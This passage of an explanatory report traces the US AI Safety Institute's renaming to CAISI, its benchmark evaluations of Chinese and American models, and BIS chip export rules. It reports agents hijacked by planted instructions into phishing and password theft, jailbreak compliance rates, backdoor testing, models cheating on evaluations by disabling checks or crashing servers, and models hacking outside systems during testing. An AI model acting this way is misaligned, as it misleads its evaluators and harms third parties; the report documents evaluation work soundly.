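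The instructions for nuclear testing were more specific. The Department of Energy had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It had to test the model both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities the original model does not show. For chemical and biological threats, the agencies had to plan safeguards so that nobody would mistake a secret test for an attempt to develop weapons.

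This division was a reasonable answer to the objection that a civilian laboratory cannot do secret work. Companies would deal with a civilian body, and agencies with clearances would handle the classified work. But AISI would sometimes have to deliver a warning based on evidence its own staff could not fully examine. NIST had faced a similar problem with Dual_EC, when it relied on the NSA's word about a random number generator too few of its own people understood. The risk was smaller this time because AISI would run its own cyber tests and could notice if the NSA's conclusions looked strange.

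On November 20, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which agencies would develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; Homeland Security; the National Institutes of Health; and the Energy Department, along with ten of its national laboratories. AISI chaired the taskforce but had no authority to give orders to the NSA, the weapons laboratories, or the other members.

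The memorandum's deadlines for testing tasks all fell after Biden left office. The earliest was February 21, 2025, 120 days after the memorandum was issued. AISI had until April to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

### Revocation and departures, January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, through an order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. AISI survived because Commerce had set it up separately, and the voluntary agreements stayed in place. But the revocation ended the instruction to make developers report, which was Commerce's only compulsory measure aimed specifically at frontier developers. Losing it changed Commerce's authority more than anything in the renaming that followed.

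NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organization, and Kelly left AISI in early February. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kelly wrote that AISI's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation", but it was unclear what the new administration planned to do with the institute.

Two weeks later, reports emerged that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Lawfare put the planned number at 497. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explained that AISI was especially exposed because the cuts targeted employees on probation, usually those in their first year, and most of AISI's staff were that new. AISI could lose the rare specialists it had just recruited solely because of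 their start dates. Elon Musk led DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind such dismissals, and his AI company, xAI, had not signed up to work with AISI.

Yet the new secretary of commerce, Howard Lutnick, did not sound as if he wanted to close AISI. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. He wanted a "light-touch model" like NIST's in cybersecurity, in which the United States sets standards and the rest of the world follows them. In the end, AISI narrowly avoided major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

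NIST changed the language of AISI's work before the institute's mission changed. In January, Trump had signed a second order on AI, number 14179, against "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI. In March, NIST told scientists who worked with AISI to remove references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Britain had also renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February and said that it would stop working on bias and disinformation.

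Axios reported in May that officials intended to rename the US institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. By June, officials had dropped "Safety" from the name.

### Lutnick's statement of June 3, 2025

Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

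This was largely wrong as a description of AISI. The institute had never issued a rule that developers had to obey, and Trump had already ended the reporting requirement. Lutnick may have meant that voluntary guidance can become a burden later, when customers demand it or a state writes it into law, as the Washington State bill would do with NIST's risk framework. But he also told the new center to help industry write voluntary standards, so he can hardly have objected to them in principle.

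The statement's list of duties is more informative than its rhetoric. The table compares those duties with the ones Raimondo and the Biden White House had given AISI.

| Subject | AISI, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with developers | Main federal contact for voluntary testing | Main federal contact for testing and joint research |
| Tests of American models | Unclassified and voluntary, before and after release | Unclassified and under voluntary agreements, with no mention of timing |
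| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Models acting autonomously | Included | Not mentioned |
| Civil rights, privacy and bias | Included where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | No specific duty | Assess their abilities, their adoption, and possible backdoors or foreign influence |
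| Other governments | Align work with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| International standards | Develop them with partners | Ensure US "dominance" |

The center kept its most technical work. It could still sign agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI and test whether their models helped with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also kept its duty to coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, so TRAINS still had a purpose.

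Lutnick dropped civil rights and bias. These had been a secondary part of AISI's testing, but they mattered a great deal to many of the outside groups that supported it. NIST had already tested face recognition systems for bias and could have measured at least some forms of it in general-purpose models.

The missing reference to autonomy is harder to interpret. "Demonstrable" suits a risk such as hacking, because a tester can show that a model has written a working attack. It is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model will evade human control, and an official who disliked speculation could use the word to exclude such work. But Lutnick introduced his three risks with "such as", so the list left room for others. He asked the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in the models of foreign adversaries. An American model could also have a backdoor, for instance if someone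 had tampered with its training data. The statement's introduction covers that case only in general terms, by mentioning vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

Assessing foreign models was the most useful addition. American companies and agencies were deciding whether to use Chinese models but could not easily check them for hidden behavior. The center also did not need permission to test a model whose developer had published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. This part of its work therefore did not depend on the goodwill of the companies it tested.

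The goal of dominating international standards is more doubtful. Every country with a technology industry promotes its own designs, and there is nothing wrong with that. But other countries adopt a voluntary standard because they trust it, and an agency that says it wants to dominate gives them a reason to be suspicious. The encryption standard AES, perhaps NIST's most successful, was a Belgian design that won an open competition.

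According to a little-noticed sentence near the end of the statement, CAISI would stay within NIST but also collaborate with other Commerce bureaus, "including BIS". Until then, the department had described the center mainly as a partner of researchers and developers. Lutnick had now formally connected it to BIS, which can refuse export licenses. A developer sharing an unreleased model might reasonably ask whether BIS could see the results, and the statement left that question open.

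NIST also lacked permanent officials in several senior posts. In slides for its advisory committee a week later, NIST (2025) listed acting officials as director, chief counsel, chief financial officer and head of the office that coordinates standards. Acting officials can run an agency competently, but they are probably less able to resist a secretary than Allen Astin was in 1953.

### What the AI Action Plan added

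Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published its general AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, sets out the plan's recommendations for each agency, and CAISI appears throughout.

Its largest task was to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and new kinds of security vulnerability. On paper this went beyond both AISI's duties and Lutnick's list, since Biden's memorandum had left nuclear testing to the Department of Energy. CAISI was supposed to work with the national security agencies and research institutions, so Energy would presumably still have done the secret part.

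CAISI and NIST would also help the government respond to AI incidents, for example by making sure that emergency teams had suitable equipment. Cybersecurity Dive mentions "fly-away kits", the portable gear that specialists take to the site of an attack. CAISI and NIST would work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to write technical standards for data centers secure enough to resist foreign governments. CAISI would also help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects, which is unusual work for part of a measurement laboratory.

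The plan also brought back some of what Lutnick had left out. It called for CAISI, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to give priority to three research fields: interpretability (how a model produces its answers), control (how to keep AI systems under human direction) and robustness against attack. The first two are central to the worry about autonomous models. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed this part of the plan along with CAISI's work on standards. The plan clearly supported research on control, but it left CAISI to decide whether to test each new model for signs of evading control.

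The administration did not change its position on social questions. In the plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework.

These were all recommendations. A White House plan can set priorities for agencies, but it cannot appropriate money or give CAISI a legal right to examine a model. The plan urged agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers, only five months after the government had prepared to dismiss many of those it already employed.

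### Was safety abandoned?

People who followed the center disagreed about what had happened to it, and Carvao, of the Harvard Kennedy School, took two rather different positions. The day after Lutnick's statement, Carvao (2025) described a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation", and noted that promising to enforce security standards contradicted promising to free innovators from them. A month later, in a second opinion article, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot between two competing visions, one that valued long-term risk reduction and public accountability and another that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first.

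Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson did not always defend the administration, and in February he had called the planned NIST cuts "a gift to China." But his group wanted the center to survive, and praising Lutnick for keeping it was also a sensible way to encourage him.

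There is good evidence that the administration kept testing American models for dangerous abilities and that other agencies stayed involved. In December 2025 NIST was still recruiting people to attack models' safeguards and to measure the models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. In January 2026 the House committee described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. TRAINS grew, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies. This evidence does not show how thorough the tests were.

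The evidence from the consortium is more mixed. NIST relaunched it in 2026 under a new name and invited members to help with a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI". FedScoop saw this as part of a continuing move away from safety. Yet one of the consortium's six working groups covers risks and impacts, and another covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, so the center's outside advisers still worked on the subject that had been removed from its mission. NIST also said that it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, which supports Carson's reading but implies that the group had stopped for a time.

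Carvao's more pessimistic reading holds up best on the social side of AI safety. In late 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still lists Lutnick's duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes nothing on civil rights, privacy or discrimination. People who cared mainly about those subjects in 2023 could rightly say that the center abandoned them, but most of the old program on engineered viruses and automated hacking remains, with foreign models added to it.

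The center's mission did not mention the risk of losing control of AI, but the Action Plan did, and some of the center's research came close to the subject. One of its research posts is about cheating on evaluations of AI agents, a problem that any tester has to solve before it can trust a good score.

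## What the center's tests measured and found, 2024 to 2026

AISI published its first results on named models in late 2024, jointly with its British counterpart. The two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Both developers have since replaced those models, so the results now matter mainly as a precedent for telling the public what the center finds in American models. The five model evaluations the center has published since are all about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

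### How an agent benchmark produces a score

Many of these evaluations use agent benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out a long task with tools. The model chooses an action, such as running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. In a "capture the flag" challenge, a common exercise in security training, the designers hide a string of characters in a deliberately vulnerable system. A program checks whether the model submits the right string, and the score is the percentage of challenges solved.

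A model that can keep trying will solve more, so the tester has to limit its effort. The center does this with "weighted tokens", tokens being the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23 percent, and all the text it processes, including text it rereads at every step, counts another 2 percent. A model that wrote 400,000 tokens, read 1 million new ones and processed 10 million in total would use

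400,000 + (0.23 × 1,000,000) + (0.02 × 10,000,000) = 830,000 weighted tokens.

That is within the limit of 1 million for each task in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the center's set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

On this set, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 39.3 percent, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The error comes from treating the 285 challenges as a sample of all the similar ones the center could have used:

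√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) ≈ 0.029.

Doubling the standard error of 2.9 points, as laboratories do when measuring lead in water, gives a range of about 33.5 to 45.1 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 48.4 ± 3.0 on the same challenges. Its 9.1-point lead is a little more than twice the combined standard error, √(2.9² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.2, so Opus 4.8 is probably better at them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (70.5 ± 2.7) beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview (65.6 ± 2.8) by only 4.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

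A smaller benchmark is much less precise. Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks, so a score of 40 percent has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

The standard error also doesn't include the effect of the tester's own choices on scores. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, budgets and the software that connects the model to its tools. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai.

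### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The center's first published evaluation of Chinese models, released on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and that it had built the private ones with universities and other agencies. In programming and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1.

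The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The jailbreak result is more informative because it gives actual rates rather than only a ratio. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

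NIST also concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use. One American model did similar work for 35 percent less on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

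DeepSeek trailed far behind American models on hacking but not on everything the center measured, although Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The center's next evaluation, in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and included the earlier models' scores. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five of the eight benchmarks.

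| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

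DeepSeek V3.1 scored within about a point of the best American model on general knowledge, and it beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), in programming.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. Its CVE-Bench score was almost 14 points higher, but that is a difference of only about two tasks, because the center's version of the benchmark had 15 tasks in the logs it reviewed that fall.

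The center also measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points. It did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but 7 percent in English, so Chinese and English speakers would face quite different risks from using it. Few people were using the model. A month after release, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

### What "eight months behind" means

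In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about 8 months. To estimate a lag like this, the center has to combine scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability and then convert the difference in ability into time.

For the first step it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

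p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The center finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all its results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

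The center then plots these scores against release dates and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from that country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag. A simpler comparison supports the result. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old. The center used different benchmarks and placed V4 six months further behind, a difference that statistical error cannot explain. The center gave V4's score a 95 percent margin of ±28 points. If GPT-5.5 marked the frontier at the time, American models had gained 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress.

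The center had good reasons to prefer its own benchmarks. It committed to them before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. Two of the center's nine were also closed to the public, so DeepSeek was much less likely to have trained on the answers. One of those two was PortBench, which tests models on rewriting a program in another programming language.

But the center's choice still affected the result, because it gave equal weight to five domains, two of which, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one benchmark each in the V4 evaluation. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in hacking and 33 in abstract reasoning, but never by more than 3 in mathematics. The center also ran only some of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the results of the rest. "About 8 months" is a fair summary of the center's tests, but a company that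 wants a model for mathematics could reasonably ignore it.

The center reversed its 2025 finding on cost. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match in price and ability, on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The center counted the full cost of each task, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. It included only tasks that both models had solved, so the figures omit money spent on failures.

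### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The GLM-5.2 assessment, published in July 2026, is the most detailed of that year's evaluations. The center downloaded the model, ran it on rented servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. The table shows percentage scores with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
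| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (programming) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

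The gaps are large on PortBench, which is private, and smaller on the public programming benchmark. One would expect this pattern if developers had trained on public problems or similar material, but it does not prove that they did. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but the center found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The July evaluation had no benchmark for abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest subjects, so the apparent drop in China's lag from 8 months to 6 in a few weeks may come partly from the change in tests.

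The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of 10 longer tasks that asked for working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but the center scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer would count against the model. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals, so these results show only how easy misuse is without retraining.

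For the safeguard tests, the center ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers add to the public product. It ran the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a customer's own server, so the comparison is not quite even. For the ability tests, the center used versions of the American models with those filters switched off. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI were evidently still giving the center special access.

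A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, the center and the British institute published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of turning a known software flaw into an attack. It did not reach the most serious stage, full control of the target program, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

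*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) acknowledges several limits. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Because of how the testers had to access Kimi K3, they ran only some of their tests, and its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, which widened the margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in this assessment, up from 21.4 percent in the center's own earlier one. The difference is more than twice the standard error of the earlier score, and neither document explains it. It is too small to change the ranking, but a measurement laboratory would normally want to know the cause.

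### Models that cheat

All these scores are valid only if the model solved the task it was given. In late 2025 the center built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating, and staff checked what the tool found. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

Some models looked up the answers online. Others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by disabling a check in a program instead of fixing the fault the check caught. Such successes made up at least 0.3 percent of the records on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench, where several models knocked a server offline without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit.

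The cheating rates are low, but they could slightly bias comparisons between countries. Every successful cheat that CAISI attributed to a named model came from an American model, although it had also checked DeepSeek models on at least two of the benchmarks. If only American models cheated successfully in the 2025 comparison with DeepSeek, the cheating made them look a little better than they were. The center warned that its tool could have missed cases and that the records came from tests it had run for other purposes.

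Outside researchers have found the same problem, sometimes on a larger scale. According to CAISI's *Background* to the study, the testing company Scale AI saw scores fall by about 15 percent when it blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models tasks they could pass only by cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. According to CyberScoop, the British institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behavior tried to cheat. A tester that does not look for cheating will therefore tend to overrate the strongest models.

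The center recommends reading the records of each test, closing loopholes, telling models plainly what they may not do, and agreeing on common rules for each benchmark. Without common rules, two testers can give the same model different scores because only one allowed it to use the internet.

### Guidance for other testers

The center has also begun writing guidance on how others should test. That work starts from NIST's criticism, in a post on open questions, that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

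NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on all similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. If a model solves 112 of 285 challenges, its accuracy on that set is 39.3 percent, and repeated runs can make this figure as precise as the tester likes. To predict how the model will do on new challenges, the tester must also account for the uncertainty that comes from which 285 were chosen, and repeated runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

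Other countries have contributed through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which the center founded in 2024. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* announced practices that the network's ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, agreed on.

The newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027. A benchmark measures what a model can do alone, but a government worried about weapons needs to know how much the model helps a person. The usual way to find out is an experiment with and without the model. Suppose a tester gives 100 volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one and lets half of them, chosen at random, use the model. If 10 of the 50 without it succeed and 18 of the 50 with it do, the uplift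 is 36 − 20 = 16 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points.

Doubling the error gives 16 ± 18 points, so the tester could not rule out that the model was no help. Recruiting more volunteers would narrow the range, but it takes time, and the developer may have released a better model before the study ends. The tester must also decide whether the other half of the volunteers may use a search engine, which can change the result considerably.

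NIST has also issued practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. These are needed because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into other organizations' systems during testing, according to disclosures in the summer of 2026 described in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies acquire AI. The agreement could matter more than any of the guides, because a vendor might lose a sale over a bad result.

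### Public reports on rivals, private results at home

The Commerce Department is trying to sell American AI abroad, and since 2025 its testing center has published evaluations only of foreign competitors' models. Lutnick's remarks on the first DeepSeek report sounded like advertising. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing its findings, but it published two more evaluations in July, both of Chinese models.

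The public has learned about the center's tests of American products mostly from the companies. OpenAI, for instance, described in a blog post how the American and British institutes had tested its systems and helped it find vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. Companies have little reason to publicize results that would embarrass them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. That is an overstatement, since both governments also test models, but it is nearly true of the results an outsider can read.

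The best reply comes from *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy. The essay points out that American developers publish extensive documentation on their models while Chinese developers do not, and that until 2026 the British institute had published only on American systems. On this view, the center is filling a gap. The White House had also told the center to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so the choice was not entirely its own. And American developers might stop sharing unreleased models if the center published every weakness it found.

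These are good reasons to publish on Chinese models, but they do not justify publishing nothing on American ones. A developer's documentation is the company's account of its own product, and the center could wait to describe a flaw until it is fixed. The center published results on two American models in 2024 and kept its access to both companies.

The same essay gives evidence that technical judgment alone does not decide what the center publishes. Its author saw the center test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, and then saw the results go unpublished for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked for the center's research to be published as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the center's work on Chinese models in particular, but argued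 that open findings help all researchers.

There is much less evidence that the center has slanted the results it does publish. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, neither of which helps American companies sell their models. Outside estimates are broadly in line with its own. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 could compete on certain security tasks. This fits the center's finding that GLM-5.2 was strong for an open-weight model.

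Some people who cite the center claim more than its evidence supports. The Just Security essay says the center has found that Chinese models align more closely with the Communist Party with every release, in both English and Chinese. But the center described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English and about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship scores.

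Outsiders cannot fully check the center's work either, because some of its most revealing tests are private. Taylor, who set up the center and now runs an AI company, wants safety benchmarks to be public and easy to interpret. Anyone could repeat a public test, but developers could also train on it, and PortBench is useful largely because they cannot train on its tasks. The center could publish a sample of the tasks and let a few outside laboratories run the rest.

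The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) criticized what the tests leave out, warning in a joint report on Chinese models that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. In June 2025, Lutnick had assigned the center to look for backdoors in foreign models, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 a year later did not test for them.

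## Export control and export promotion under one secretary, 2018 to 2026

The secretary of commerce, who is responsible for the center's tests of Chinese models, also decides which American chips the developers of those models may buy, and is supposed to help American companies sell abroad. Congress partly wrote this conflict into law. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 makes national security the main purpose of export controls, but it also requires officials to fully consider the effect on the American economy before using them. A BIS official who worries about the sales of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is therefore following the statute. Critics make the narrower objection that the people who want the sales can also delay or weaken the controls.

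### How BIS decides

Whether an export needs a license depends on what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS's control list gives each controlled product a code. In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, "3" means electronics and "A" means equipment. In 4E091, which BIS created in 2025 for the weights of some AI models, "4" means computers and "E" means technology. The code determines which countries the product can go to without a license. Even for those countries, the exporter may need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies and people, or if the exporter knows that the buyer plans a prohibited use, such as building missiles.

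BIS also claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Without that authority it could do little to control Nvidia's chips, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them.

For many kinds of export, BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. An application under a "presumption of denial" will almost certainly be refused, while one under "case-by-case review" has a real chance of approval. When the Departments of Defense, State and Energy disagree with Commerce about an application, the application goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, hears the other agencies and usually decides alone. An agency that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, which decides by majority vote and in which Commerce has only one vote. The Entity List has its own committee, which can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous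 vote to remove one.

BIS can also restrict an export without changing any list, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a named export now needs a license. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. Nvidia got one in August 2022 about its two best AI chips, and in June 2026 BIS applied its export powers to Anthropic's models. The 2018 act largely exempts BIS from the duty to take public comments before it issues a rule and from the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency, and few other American regulators can act as quickly or with as little explanation.

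### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It defined an advanced chip partly by a score, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992.

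The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the data exchange test and kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP), with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 limit for a chip of its density. Its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

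| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | License needed from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Free until October 2023, then license needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, then license needed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |

The 2023 rules also reached beyond China. BIS extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also began to require a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company was receiving them in a third country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have put the chips in a data center in Malaysia.

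Officials had to understand chip design to write these rules, because otherwise they could not have seen why the A800 was a problem. But BIS still took a year to respond to that one redesigned chip.

### Two attempts to cover the models themselves

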